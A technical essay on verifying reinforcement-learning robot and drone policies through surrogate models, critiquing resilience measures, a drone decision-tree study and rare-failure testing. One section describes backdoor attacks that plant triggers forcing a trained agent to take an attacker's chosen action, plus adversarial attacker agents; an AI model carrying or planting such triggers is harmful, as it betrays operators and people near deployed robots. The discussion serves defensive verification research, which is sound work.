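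Such an average is easy to compute on a Markov chain. The analyst multiplies the probability of each move by the chance of success from the state it leads to, then divides by the chance of success from the state it leaves. In the example, the probability of moving from critical to low risk rises from 0.6 to $0.6 \times \frac{7/9}{2/3} = 0.7$, and the probability of moving to a crash drops to zero. Successful runs spend an average of 15.6 steps at low risk and 1.9 steps critical. If a critical step counts as a deviation of 1 and a low-risk step as 0, resilience is $1 - 1.9/17.5$, or about 0.89.

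Recovery has the same problem, although Dong and colleagues give another reason for leaving it out of their experiments. They write that PRISM and a similar tool, STORM, cannot calculate averages for nested formulas, in which one "eventually" stands inside another. This was out of date for PRISM. Dave Parker, one of its developers, listed averages for a class of formulas that includes nested ones among the new features when he announced version 4.4. PRISM's news page dates that release to July 2017, four years before the study. The manual gives an example of this form, the average cost of reaching one goal and then a second.

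But the feature would not have given a useful answer. A robot that finishes without becoming critical never satisfies "critical, then low risk", and neither does one that crashes from its first critical situation. The recovery formula as written is therefore infinite for almost any realistic robot, and so is the average number of steps in the detection formula.

A deadline solves the problem. The chance that a critical robot is back at low risk within five steps is

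$$0.6\,(1 + 0.3 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^3 + 0.3^4) \approx 0.855.$$

This is an ordinary PCTL query with a finite answer. Unlike an average over successful recoveries, it also distinguishes robots that recover slowly from robots that never recover.

### What the experiments found

To find out how many test runs the chain needs, Dong and colleagues gradually increased the number to 500. Safety, robustness, detection and resilience were stable from about 300 runs, and they used 300 afterwards. They did not calculate confidence intervals, although they cite a method for doing so. For a safety of 0.78 estimated directly from 300 independent runs, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

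Stability also gives little information about rare events. A fault that occurs in one run in a thousand has a 74% chance of being absent from 300 runs, in which case the chain gives it zero probability. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) warn in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics and Autonomous Systems* that unexplored states may lead an agent to make wrong and hazardous decisions. A chain built only from recorded runs contains no information about such states.

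The second experiment tracked the properties over the first 300 episodes of training. The scores fluctuated widely at first and then stabilized, but training did not improve resilience or detection. Dong and colleagues conclude that standard training is not enough and that engineers need training objectives written for these properties.

The third experiment varied the sensor noise strength from 0.1 to 2.0, with a new chain for each level. Measured resilience rose with the noise. Bad sensors are unlikely to make a robot more resilient, and the measure rose partly because it leaves out runs that crash.

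This effect can be large. In the example, suppose noise raises the robot's probability of crashing in a critical situation from 0.1 to 0.5 per step and lowers its probability of returning to low risk from 0.6 to 0.2. Safety falls from 0.78 to 0.41 and robustness from 0.67 to 0.12, but resilience rises from 0.89 to 0.96 because the few runs that still succeed are mostly those in which the robot was hardly ever in a critical situation. If crashed runs are included, the robot spends 12.5% of its steps in critical situations both with and without the noise, so the whole improvement comes from excluding those runs.

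The same effect makes the training result hard to interpret. When a policy learns to survive dangerous situations, runs that would have ended in a crash enter the average, along with all the time they spent near obstacles. The policy's resilience score can then stay flat or fall even as the policy improves. Engineers who use this measure should report it together with safety, or count the deviation up to the end of every run, including runs that crash.

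Noise may also affect the risk levels. Dong and colleagues note that the analyst can determine the level from the sensor readings. If those readings include the added noise, a robot that is standing still can appear to change level.

### What merging states hides

Even a Markov chain built from unlimited test runs can give wrong results for recovery. Suppose a robot gets into two kinds of critical situation equally often. In one, it is passing a corner and always returns to low risk after one step. In the other, it is stuck in a dead end, where at each step it stays critical with probability 0.8 and crashes with probability 0.2. The distance to the nearest obstacle is the same in both, so the analyst assigns them to the same risk level.

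Two average visits, one of each kind, contain six moves: one back to low risk, four that stay critical and one crash. At each step, a critical robot in the merged chain therefore has a 1/6 chance of returning to low risk, a 2/3 chance of staying critical and a 1/6 chance of crashing.

| | Robot | Merged chain |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to "critical" that end in a crash | 50% | 50% |
| Average length of a visit | 3 steps | 3 steps |
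| Still critical after ten steps | 5.4% | 1.7% |
| Back at low risk after one step | 50% | 17% |
| Average time to return, for visits that end in a return | 1 step | 3 steps |

The chain gives the right crash probability, so it passes any comparison with the recorded crash rate. But it gets recovery wrong, making successful recoveries look three times as slow as they are and underestimating how often the robot stays in danger for a long time. It also gets resilience wrong, because every visit to "critical" in a successful run takes one step in reality and three on average in the chain.

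If this robot is still critical after one step, it is in a dead end and will crash unless someone intervenes. The merged chain still gives it an even chance of recovering, whether it has been critical for one step or twenty. An engineer who used the chain to decide when to call a human operator would wait too long.

The remedy here is to split the state into "critical for one step" and "critical for longer". From the first, the robot returns with probability 0.5, stays critical with probability 0.4 and crashes with probability 0.1. From the second, it stays with probability 0.8 and crashes with probability 0.2. This chain gives the correct figure of 5.4% after ten steps. The analyst can tell that a split is needed by comparing the recorded lengths of critical visits with those the original chain predicts.

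But each split leaves fewer observations per state, and a real robot may need many splits, by heading, speed or obstacle shape. In their workshop slides, *EnnCore*, Dong, Zhao and Huang (2022) list building an accurate chain from fewer samples as an open challenge.

An analyst can also find out how often the robot recovers within five steps by counting the critical situations in the test data that ended within five steps. This doesn't require a chain, so it avoids merging error. The chain is more useful for questions that can't be answered directly from the recordings. Dong and colleagues mention that an analyst can adjust the chain with evidence from other sources, such as expert knowledge or a traditional hazard analysis. The analyst could then work out, for example, how a more reliable motor would change the probability of a crash during a whole mission.

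### Other definitions of resilience

Whether a chain covers resilience depends on the definition, and researchers measure resilience in different units. Dong and colleagues average a deviation over random noise. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define resilience as the smallest number of disturbances an attacker needs to cause the largest possible loss of reward, and robustness as the largest loss an attacker can cause with a fixed number.

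To measure this, they train a second agent as the attacker. At each step, it either does nothing or forces the policy to take the action with the lowest expected reward, at a cost of 1. At the end of the episode, it receives the reward that the policy failed to earn. They tested three policies that balance a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps, each trained with a different algorithm:

| Policy | Forced actions for near-total loss | Reward lost with at most five forced actions |
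|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.95 | 462.5 |
| PPO2 | 7.72 | 268.2 |
| A2C | 8.71 | 224 |

The policies look similar in the first column but very different in the second, so one number does not describe well how a policy withstands attacks. The attackers acted mostly in the first steps of an episode. Behzadan and Hsu call their resilience figures a loose lower bound, but an attacker that has not learned the best strategy uses more disturbances than necessary, so the true minimum may be lower than they report.

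The risk-level chain cannot reproduce this measure because it has no actions for an attacker to change. The method does use a surrogate when the tester can't see inside the policy. The tester trains an imitation of the policy to estimate which action is worst, then uses that estimate to attack the original. A poor imitation weakens the attack, but any loss the attack causes is a real loss for the original policy, so this use of a surrogate avoids the problem of transfer.

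Resilience has yet another meaning in an earlier paper, *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017). Behzadan and Munir attacked agents during training and found that the agents could recover from intermittent attacks by adjusting their policies. A deployed network whose weights no longer change cannot be resilient in this sense, so no model of its behaviour can cover this kind of resilience.

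In control theory, several recent papers define resilience as the largest disturbance a system can take while still meeting its specification. *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses this definition for controllers that have to reach a target in time or avoid obstacles. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) states it for a starting state $x$, a specification $\psi$ and a fixed number of steps. In simplified notation,

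$$g_\psi(x) = \sup\{\varepsilon \ge 0 : \text{every run from } x \text{ with disturbances of size at most } \varepsilon \text{ satisfies } \psi\}.$$

The corridor robot from earlier halves its distance from the centre line at every step. If a gust can also push it sideways by up to $\varepsilon$ at each step, a robot that starts on the centre line can drift by at most $\varepsilon(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots) = 2\varepsilon$. If it has to stay within one metre of the line for any number of steps, its resilience is half a metre.

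Resilience is a worst-case property, so direct verification tools suit it much better than a Markov chain. They can test increasing values of $\varepsilon$ until a proof fails, and the last value proved is a lower limit on the resilience. A chain built from random noise can only show how often the robot failed at the noise levels tested.

Other definitions are closer to recovery. *Maximally Resilient Controllers* describes a framework that combines recoverability, which is how quickly a system recovers from a failure, with durability, which is how well it avoids failures afterwards. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies both ideas to groups of agents after a change in their environment. Its recovery time includes the time until all agents act optimally again, which it sets to infinity if they never do. This is a sensible way to record a failure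 in a single run, but in an average over runs, as in Dong and colleagues' formula, one such failure makes the average infinite regardless of the other runs.

Engineers could estimate durability on the risk-level chain, but they would have to assume that a robot is as safe after its tenth narrow escape as after its first, which would be false if the robot had a damaged wheel.

*Energetic Resilience under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) measures resilience by the maximum extra energy a system needs to meet its specification under disturbance, compared with normal operation. An analyst could attach recorded energy use to the transitions of a Markov chain, but this would give an average rather than the maximum.

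### Does the chain cover more than earlier surrogates?

Dong and colleagues claim to cover more properties than earlier surrogates do, but they did not check recovery, one of their five properties. They also cite work by Behzadan and colleagues that measures the resilience and robustness of policies, so assessing resilience was not new.

Their Markov chain is also a surrogate, but it has one advantage for transferring results to the original policy. It is built from runs of that policy, so it has no imitation error. The remaining errors come from limited sampling, merged states and the artificial clock.

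The wider coverage comes from the recorded interaction with the environment, which an engineer can add to any surrogate of the policy. For example, an engineer could run a decision tree in the same maze, sort its runs into the same risk levels and calculate the same kinds of scores. Differences between the tree's scores and the network's would show some of the properties for which the tree is a poor substitute.

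## Do task completion and cooperation carry over as well as safety?

A surrogate's safety results can be closer to the network's, in percentage points, than its task completion and cooperation results. But safety failures are rare, so even a large relative error in them amounts to few percentage points. Most of the evidence comes from *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, a paper for the 2026 robotics conference IROS in which Ahmad Farooq and Kamran Iqbal compared decision trees and networks property by property.

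### Five drones and three targets

In the main experiment, five drones search a 20 by 20 grid for three stationary targets. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves one cell up, down, left or right. It senses targets only within two cells but can exchange messages with drones up to eight cells away. Each message is one of 128 codes, and the drones learn during training what to use them for. The reward is 10 for each target and another 100 for capturing all three, minus 1 per collision and 0.01 per step. A run ends after 200 steps or when the team has captured every target.

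Messages can strongly affect whether a team completes such a task. In *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained teams of four for search and rescue on a grid of the same size, with moving obstacles. Teams that chose when to send short coded messages succeeded in 38.8% of runs, compared with 13.8% for teams without messages. A surrogate that reproduces the use of messages inaccurately may therefore also be inaccurate on task completion.

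### From networks to a model checker

Farooq and Iqbal fitted one decision tree per drone to 100,000 recorded decisions from 1,000 runs. They don't describe using Viper's further rounds, in which the trees act and the network corrects them. Trees that received only the network's 14 observations chose the same action as the network in 78.2% of held-out states. Agreement rose to 97.9% with up to 50 hand-designed features, such as the number of drones in range and the messages received. Each tree has about 1,800 yes-or-no tests.

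The tree's most common test is the distance to the nearest target, which the model computes from the true positions. A network can't sense a target more than two cells away, so the tree may react to a target that the network could have information about only from messages or memory.

To translate the trees for the model checker PRISM, Farooq and Iqbal expressed every test in whole numbers. For example, "distance at most 3.5 cells" becomes "squared distance at most 12". The resulting Markov chain starts the drones at random positions and adds noise to represent imitation errors. At each leaf, the drone takes the tree's action with a probability equal to how often that action matched the network's on held-out data. Otherwise, it takes a different action at random.

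A joint model of five drones would have too many states, so PRISM checks collisions for each of the ten pairs separately. Farooq and Iqbal then add the ten probabilities. If the ten figures are correct, their sum is never lower than the probability that at least one pair collides. For three drones, where a joint model was still feasible, the sum over pairs was 0.12% and the joint model gave 0.10%.

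But the drones in a pair also respond to the other three. The model represents those three by how often they moved in each direction in 1,000 separate runs, sorted into 48 situations by region of the grid, number of neighbours and distance. The surrogate combines a decision tree with something like Dong and colleagues' Markov chain, so it can have both imitation errors and errors from merging different situations. Verification took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

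### The eighteen properties

Farooq and Iqbal wrote 18 properties in PCTL, each with a required probability:

- Five concern safety: collisions, leaving the grid, keeping a minimum separation, deadlock and staying in radio contact. The model met all five.
- Six concern progress, such as capturing at least one target. The model failed one of them, because the team captured all targets within 200 steps with a probability of 43.8%, and the requirement was 50%.
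- Seven concern cooperation, such as passing on news of a target, capturing targets in a coordinated way and sharing the work. The model failed one, since the drones took on different roles with a probability of 68.8%, and the requirement was 75%.

That makes 16 of 18, but the count contains a mistake. It includes "at least three targets captured", which must have a probability of 70%. There are only three targets, and Farooq and Iqbal evaluate every property over 200 steps, so this is the same event as capturing all targets within 200 steps. If its probability is 43.8%, both properties fail and at most 15 are met. Farooq and Iqbal also report a task success rate of 73.8% for the networks, but don't explain how this fits with the networks capturing all targets in only 48.2% of test runs.

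The radio-contact result is also hard to reconcile with the set-up. The formula requires the whole team to stay connected throughout the run, and its reported probability is 94.3%. But two drones placed independently at random on this grid are within eight cells of each other only about 34% of the time. A given drone therefore starts out of range of all four others in at least $(1-0.34)^4$, or about 19%, of runs. Either the starting positions were not independent or PRISM checked something other than the printed formula.

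The source for the 1% limit on collisions is also doubtful. Farooq and Iqbal say that a US Federal Aviation Administration circular, *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (1983), sets this limit for unmanned aircraft. The agency's summary describes the circular as a warning to pilots about midair collisions, with advice on training, procedures and scanning the sky. The summary contains no probability and no reference to unmanned aircraft.

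### How the trees and the networks compare

Farooq and Iqbal ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and compared six of the 18 properties. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the relative increase in failures. A failure is a collision, a boundary violation or a run that does not achieve the stated result.

| Property | Tree model | Network | Difference in points | Printed 95% margin | Extra failures in the tree model |
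|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | ±0.09 | 50% |
| Boundary violation | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | ±0.26 | 17% |
| Separation kept | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | ±0.29 | 27% |
| At least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | ±0.25 | 38% |
| All targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | ±0.98 | 8% |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | ±0.68 | 27% |

Farooq and Iqbal conclude that safety transfers closely and that progress and cooperation transfer less well. The differences for the three safety properties are small in percentage points, but so is the difference for capturing at least one target, which is a task-completion property. Failures are rare for all four properties. If a network collides in 0.2% of runs, a tree model's collision rate can't be 4.4 points lower, and the tree would have to be very bad for its rate to be 4.4 points higher.

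The last column gives almost the opposite ranking. The tree model has 50% more collisions than the networks but only 8% more runs that miss a target. The collision ratio is rough because the networks' figure corresponds to only about 20 collisions, and rounding adds to the uncertainty. Even so, the table doesn't establish that safety transfers better. A difference of 0.1 percentage points can be ignored if the collision limit is 1%, but if the limit were 0.25%, the networks would pass and the tree model would fail.

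Each safety difference exceeds the margin printed beside it (only slightly for collisions), although the paper states that they all lie within the 95% confidence intervals. The margins match the sampling error expected in the networks' results from 10,000 runs. So the differences are small but probably real, at least for separation, where the difference is twice the margin.

The tree model does worse than the networks on all six properties, so its errors are on the cautious side. It also meets and fails the same requirements as the networks, and both fail to capture all targets often enough. If that requirement had been 45% instead of 50%, the networks would have met it and the tree would have failed. A surrogate is not always pessimistic, since the tree for Dmitruka and Freivalds' power grid outperformed its network.

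Twelve properties were not compared between the tree model and the networks, including deadlock, radio contact and the drones' different roles. The tree model fails the requirement on roles, but the networks may not. They would meet it if they scored 6.2 points higher than the tree model, and they scored 4.4 points higher on capturing all targets. The 10,000 test runs could probably have provided most of the missing comparisons without new simulation, if the recordings included the messages.

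The same comparison is hard to find elsewhere. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) describes simplified policies verified for unsafe states on cart-pole and lunar landing, and for failure to reach a goal on two other tasks. A difference between the two kinds of property could therefore be a difference between tasks. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), the surrogate replaces a camera, and verification settles more than 80% of the state space on a benchmark. The evidence for transfer is how closely generated images match held-out simulated ones, which does not measure how far the probability of any particular property might shift.

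### Where the differences come from

Farooq and Iqbal explain the pattern in their results by where the trees and networks disagree. They report that 68% of the disagreements occur when a drone has at least three others in radio range, and only 7% occur when another drone is within two cells. They infer that the trees' mistakes affect coordination more than collisions.

This conclusion also requires knowing how often each situation occurs. The networks keep the drones apart, so a drone may rarely be within two cells of another. If this happens in 5% of visited states and accounts for 7% of the disagreements, then with 2.1% disagreement overall, the trees would be wrong in $0.07 \times 2.1 / 5$, or about 2.9%, of these states, which is worse than their average. Similarly, if a drone has three others in range 68% of the time, the trees are no less accurate in crowded regions than elsewhere.

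In another test, the analysts removed the random actions they had added to the model. The collision probability fell from 0.3% to 0.25% and boundary violations from 2.1% to 1.9%, while separation improved from 97.2% to 97.6%. So this noise caused about half the difference in collisions and two-thirds of the differences in boundary violations and separation. Removing it changed the progress properties by less than 0.3 points and the cooperation properties by less than 0.5, so it explains little of the differences of 4.4 and 3.7 points.

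These larger differences must come mainly from the trees' own mistakes or from the simplified neighbours. If each tree matches its network 97.9% of the time and the errors are independent, all five match at only about 90% of steps. When one drone makes a mistake, the others face a situation that may be rare in their training data. The simplified neighbours could also contribute, because they move according to average frequencies and don't respond to particular messages. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that the model may miss effects that pass through more than two drones.

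Running teams of trees in the simulator could separate the two causes. Any difference between their results and the networks' would be imitation error, and any difference from PRISM's results would come from the model built around the trees. Farooq and Iqbal report no such runs.

Other research suggests that separately fitted trees do lose coordination. *MAVIPER* (2022) presents two multi-agent versions of Viper. One fits each tree independently, and the other grows the trees together, predicting each agent's behaviour from its expected tree. The trees grown together coordinated better on three tasks. Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, explain that a tree's partners in such a team may perform worse than the original networks. Their method, HydraViper, fits the trees separately but trains them all on states in which a bad joint action would harm the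 team most.

Both methods aim for a good team score, but as with a single tree, a good score does not show that the trees behave like the networks. One tree may make up for another's mistakes, so the team may capture as many targets as the networks do while acting differently.

### How firm the collision figure is

The trees' collision probability of 0.3% is well below the 1% limit, but Farooq and Iqbal make a mistake when they allow for errors. They put the error for each pair of drones at up to 0.08 percentage points and write that the total stays well below 1%. A team of seven has 21 pairs, so the errors alone could add up to 1.68 points. Even with five drones, ten pairs could add 0.8 points to the 0.3%, for a total of 1.1%.

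The calculation probably exaggerates the error. Halving the number of calibration runs changed the whole team's collision probability by 0.08 points, so the change per pair was presumably much smaller. But a single comparison can't establish a worst case.

The bound $H\varepsilon$ does not help either, and Farooq and Iqbal call it vacuous for these trees. It is even weaker for a team because any of the five drones can disagree at each step, which raises the bound from 4.2 to $200 \times 5 \times 0.021 = 21$.

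Farooq and Iqbal propose a more careful method for the simplified neighbours. For each action, the model would contain a range that includes the true frequency with 99% confidence, instead of a single estimate. PRISM could then compute the highest collision probability that these ranges allow. They expect a result of about 0.8% and two to three times the running time.

That estimate assumes ranges three to five percentage points wide, which is too narrow for their data. Half of the situations that occurred have 87 or fewer samples. With 87 samples, the standard method they name gives a range 5.9 points wide for an action that never occurred and almost 30 points wide for one that occurred half the time. The resulting bound could be well above 0.8%. It would also still apply only to the trees, because the ranges do not account for disagreements between the trees and the networks.

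The grid model misses some collisions because it counts one only when two drones are in the same cell. Two drones that swap neighbouring cells in one step would pass through each other unnoticed. A finer grid would help, but Farooq and Iqbal expect continuous movement to require 10 to 100 times as many states. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues prove in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that no algorithm can decide safety for every system controlled by a decision tree, even when the system moves in the simplest ways. Dividing time into steps makes verification possible up to a time limit, but it weakens the guarantee for the continuous system.

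### What the surrogate adds to 10,000 test runs

Farooq and Iqbal tested the networks directly in 10,000 independent runs, so the collision probability can be estimated without the trees. They saw about 20 collisions, which puts the probability between roughly 0.12% and 0.31%, with 95% confidence. This estimate does not assume that the trees behave like the networks.

Model checking is usually more precise than testing. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains that simulation estimates a probability from sampled runs, while a model checker computes it on the whole Markov chain, up to a small numerical error. This precision matters most for rare events. Testing alone needs about three million collision-free runs to show that the probability of a collision is below one in a million. A model checker can compute such a probability directly,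 but only for the surrogate. If the surrogate's collision probability can differ from the network's by 0.1 percentage points, which is 1,000 in a million, the computed value can't show that the network's probability is below one in a million.

Farooq and Iqbal give two other reasons to build the trees. One is that people can inspect them. A full tree is too large to read, but an engineer can trace the paths that lead to likely collisions and extract a part with 8 to 15 nodes. The two used the trees this way to investigate the weak division of roles, and found that the relevant decisions depended mostly on the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones in range. They concluded that the drones specialise when an opportunity arises, not according to a plan. This is a reasonable hypothesis about the networks, but a tree can use only the features its designers supplied, so a plan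 stored in a network's memory might not show up in the tree.

The other reason is that an engineer can change the starting positions in the model and verify the trees again without refitting them, which would be useful for a fleet that takes off from a single base. But the surrogate has been tested least in such cases. Farooq and Iqbal measured fidelity on runs from random starting positions and note that their guarantees do not extend to clustered or hostile starts. Drones that start close together would spend more time in crowded regions, where most of the known disagreements lie, and the neighbours' average frequencies might no longer apply. The engineer could instead simulate the networks from the new positions. The trees would be more useful for choosing which positions to simulate, because even an imperfect model can point to dangerous ones.

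A surrogate can also reduce the number of real tests needed without replacing them entirely. *X4Val* (2026) describes a model that predicts the result of a real test from a description of the scenario. The engineer averages its predictions over many scenarios, then corrects the average by the mean error found in a smaller number of real tests. The estimate has no systematic error even if the model is poor, as long as the tests used for the correction were not used to choose the model.

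With the drones, an engineer could run the trees from very many starting positions and the networks from a few hundred of the same ones. Suppose each policy's outcome depends only on the starting position, and in 10% of starts only the trees or only the networks capture all targets. The variance of the correction is then about 0.10 per test, compared with 0.25 for the networks' results alone. The engineer would need about 40% as many tests of the networks for the same accuracy. The saving would be small in a grid simulation but could be large with real drones.

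For collisions, the same method could increase the variance. If the trees collide in 0.3% of starts and the networks in 0.2%, but never in the same starts, their results differ in 0.5% of starts, and the correction has a variance of about 0.005, compared with 0.002 for the networks alone. Similar collision rates therefore do not show that the surrogate can predict which runs will fail, and Farooq and Iqbal compare only the rates.

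### Building the chain from the network itself

An engineer can also avoid imitation error by computing the network's action in every state it can reach. *COOL-MC* (2026) describes a tool of the same name that does this. It starts in the initial state, looks up the network's action, adds every possible next state with its probability, and repeats this until it finds no new states. A model checker then analyses the resulting Markov chain. In one example, a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons each orders blood platelets. A typical check is whether the probability of running out within 200 steps is below 5%. The result holds for the network itself, provided the model of supply and demand is right.

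Gross (2025), in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, used COOL-MC on several networks that take turns, so Farooq and Iqbal's statement that such tools handle only single agents is no longer quite true. For three agents collecting coins on a 4 by 4 grid, COOL-MC built and checked a chain of 199 states in 47 seconds, and the collision probability was 0.36. But the analysis of a full battle in a version of the game Pokémon did not finish within 24 hours, and the largest chain completed had 6,720 states. Farooq and Iqbal's models have about 160,000 states for each pair of drones.

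Gross's agents also observe the whole state and need no memory. The drones' networks are recurrent, so a chain built from them would have to include their memory in every state. The trees largely avoid this problem because fewer than 5% of their tests use the drone's recent history.

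## Which faults of a network can a surrogate fail to reproduce?

A surrogate can match a network closely in tests and still fail to reproduce a serious fault in the network. This happens when the fault appears only in situations the tests never include, or when it depends on something the surrogate leaves out. The studies below found such faults in trained networks, but few also built a surrogate. The claim that a surrogate would miss these faults therefore rests mostly on how surrogates are made, not on experiments.

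### States that normal runs rarely reach

Like a Markov chain built from test runs, a tree fitted to recorded runs contains no information about states that the runs missed. Suppose one step in a million falls in a certain region. The chance that 100,000 independent sampled steps all miss it is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.90.$$

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* builds its drones' trees from samples of this size and computes the fidelity score on another 20,000 decisions. If steps were independent, those 20,000 would miss the region with probability 0.98. In practice, visits to a rare region tend to cluster, which makes missing it even more likely. Yet a fleet of 100 robots that each make ten decisions a second would record a step in the region about every 17 minutes on average.

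A surrogate may miss a fault even if the sample includes the region where it occurs. A tree with 1,801 leaves and 100,000 examples averages about 55 examples per leaf, so one unusual action can end up in a leaf where the other examples determine the prediction.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) measured how rare failures can be in a simulated humanoid trained to stand without falling. Training took just under 300,000 episodes, and in the median case the finished agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes, more than training took, for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall. Of 50 versions of the agent from different stages of training, 36 never fell in random tests. The Go2 robot policy in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) fails about 3.6 times in 10,000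 runs, or on average about once every 2,800 runs.

Neither study fitted a surrogate to the policy. If one were fitted to a sample of 1,000 runs of the humanoid, that sample would have less than a 1% chance of including a fall. A tree fitted to it might or might not fall from the same position as the network, but its behaviour there would not be evidence of how the network behaves.

Uesato and colleagues found failures in fewer tests with a different kind of surrogate, a second network trained to predict the chance of a fall from the starting position. The finished agent fell too rarely to provide examples, so they used falls by earlier, weaker versions. By testing the positions with the highest predicted risk first, they found a fall after a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. This method depends on the finished agent failing in similar situations to the weaker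 ones. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) also uses a surrogate to find dangerous starting states, then corrects the estimated failure probability to account for testing those states more often. Both methods use the surrogate only to choose where to test, and observe the failures in the real system.

A verifier can find a rare fault as easily as a common one, because it searches the whole input region regardless of how often each input occurs. The engineer must specify a region that includes the rare states and an action that is forbidden there, as Amir and colleagues did for the Turtlebot. The humanoid would be much harder to verify, since no single action counts as a fall. The verifier would have to analyze the closed loop over many steps with a model of the whole body, which is probably beyond current tools.

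### Planted triggers

An attacker who can tamper with training can plant a *trigger*, an input pattern that makes the network take an action the attacker chose. Without the pattern, the network behaves normally. *TrojDRL* (2019) claims to present the first such attack on deep reinforcement learning agents.

In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) tested a stronger attack on six tasks, including merging onto a highway, trading bitcoin and playing Atari games. For each task, they trained a clean agent and several tampered ones. On average, the tampered agents earned at least 96.5% of the clean agent's reward in every task. To measure the trigger's effect, they added its pattern to every observation in recordings of ordinary episodes and counted how often the tampered agents chose the attacker's action. The agents chose it 100% of the time in all six tasks.

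Their theory assumes that observations with the trigger never occur in normal operation. Under that assumption, recording more ordinary runs would not help a surrogate reproduce the fault, although it would eventually cover the one-in-a-million region. A tree could agree with the network in every recorded state and still lack the fault.

Rathbun and colleagues did not fit a surrogate to their agents, so this last step is an argument, not an experimental result. A defence in *TMT* (2026) relies on the same possibility. It aims to produce a copy of a tampered robot policy that performs the task as before but no longer reacts to the trigger. It starts with an exact copy, shows it pairs of images, one clean and one with the trigger, and trains it to respond to both as the original responds to the clean one. This is a repair if the engineer replaces the original with the copy, but if the original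 remains in use, tests of the copy would not reveal that the original still reacts to the trigger.

A clean training record does not rule out a trigger, because *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes attacks through tampered software components and attacks on networks that are already trained.

Direct verification can find a trigger if the specification includes it. An engineer who knows the pattern can define the input set $X$ as all normal observations with the pattern added, and the forbidden output as the attacker's action. If the pattern is unknown, the engineer has to allow for every plausible one. An ordinary local robustness check will often miss the trigger because it allows only small changes to each pixel, and a trigger can change a few pixels a lot.

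How much computation a broader check needs depends on the assumed shape of the pattern. In an image of 84 by 84 pixels, a 3 by 3 patch can be in 6,724 positions, so an engineer could verify each position separately for a given image. But there are about $10^{14}$ ways to choose four separate pixels. A proof for all patches would also not show whether the network reacts to some other pattern.

### Inputs that the surrogate leaves out

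Many networks take camera or screen images as input, while their surrogates take a few numbers, such as the positions of objects. Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree is one example.

Let $\varphi(x)$ be the object positions in an image $x$, and let $T$ be the tree. If a change of background colour turns $x$ into $x'$ without moving any object, then $\varphi(x) = \varphi(x')$ and therefore

$$T(\varphi(x)) = T(\varphi(x')).$$

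The tree is perfectly robust to the new colour by construction, whatever the network does. A check of this property on the tree therefore always succeeds and provides no evidence about the network, even if the tree has 100% fidelity on ordinary images.

Networks react to details that should not matter. As *TrojDRL* notes, researchers have long known that tiny changes to an image can alter a network's output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes a test for larger changes. Agents trained on the original version of an Atari game play modified versions without further training. Some versions only change colours, and others simplify the game. Each agent plays each version for 30 episodes, with three random seeds. An agent that has learned the task as intended should do at least as well as before, so a lower score suggests that it relied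 on a superficial cue. A tree that receives only object positions would get the same score after a colour change, provided the software that locates the objects still works.

A verifier that works on the image network can check such a change. For a background colour, the specification needs only one variable. If $m$ marks the background pixels and $c$ is the shift in brightness, the input set is

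$$X = \{x + c\,m : -0.2 \le c \le 0.2\},$$

and the network must choose the same action throughout. One variable is much easier to search than thousands of independent pixels. But the proof covers only this image and this kind of change, and says nothing about glare or a dirty lens.

Another option is to remove the unwanted inputs from the network as well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) describes a method that blanks out every pixel that is not part of an object before the image reaches the network. A policy trained this way cannot react to the background, so a surrogate that omits the background loses less. According to the paper, too much compression can discard details the task requires.

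### Memory

A recurrent network also uses its memory of earlier observations, so it can output different actions in two runs that reach the same observation $o$. A surrogate that receives only $o$ has to output the same action in both.

Suppose a robot is next to an obstacle, and the network turns away with 87% of the memories it could have there but drives into the obstacle with the other 13%. If each memory occurs equally often, a tree fitted to the observations will choose the majority action and turn away every time. An engineer could then prove that the tree never collides at this position. The network's collisions would only lower the tree's fidelity score slightly, as harmless disagreements elsewhere also would. A Markov chain of risk levels has a similar problem, because it merges memories as well as positions.

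Shares of this size do occur. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten recurrent policies for each of several tasks, including navigation on grids of three sizes. They fixed the robot's position and observation and estimated the share of its possible memories that led to a collision.

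To exclude impossible memories, they recorded which memories occurred at each position during training and trained a classifier to recognise plausible ones. Their method draws memories at random, keeps those the classifier accepts and runs the network on each. The table gives averages from a million draws, with 99% confidence margins.

| Grid | Share of plausible memories that lead to a collision | Share without the classifier | Time for an exact method |
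|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.4% (±1.0 points) | 23.9% | 216 s |
| 8 × 8 | 13.4% (±1.1 points) | 21.2% | 1,051 s |
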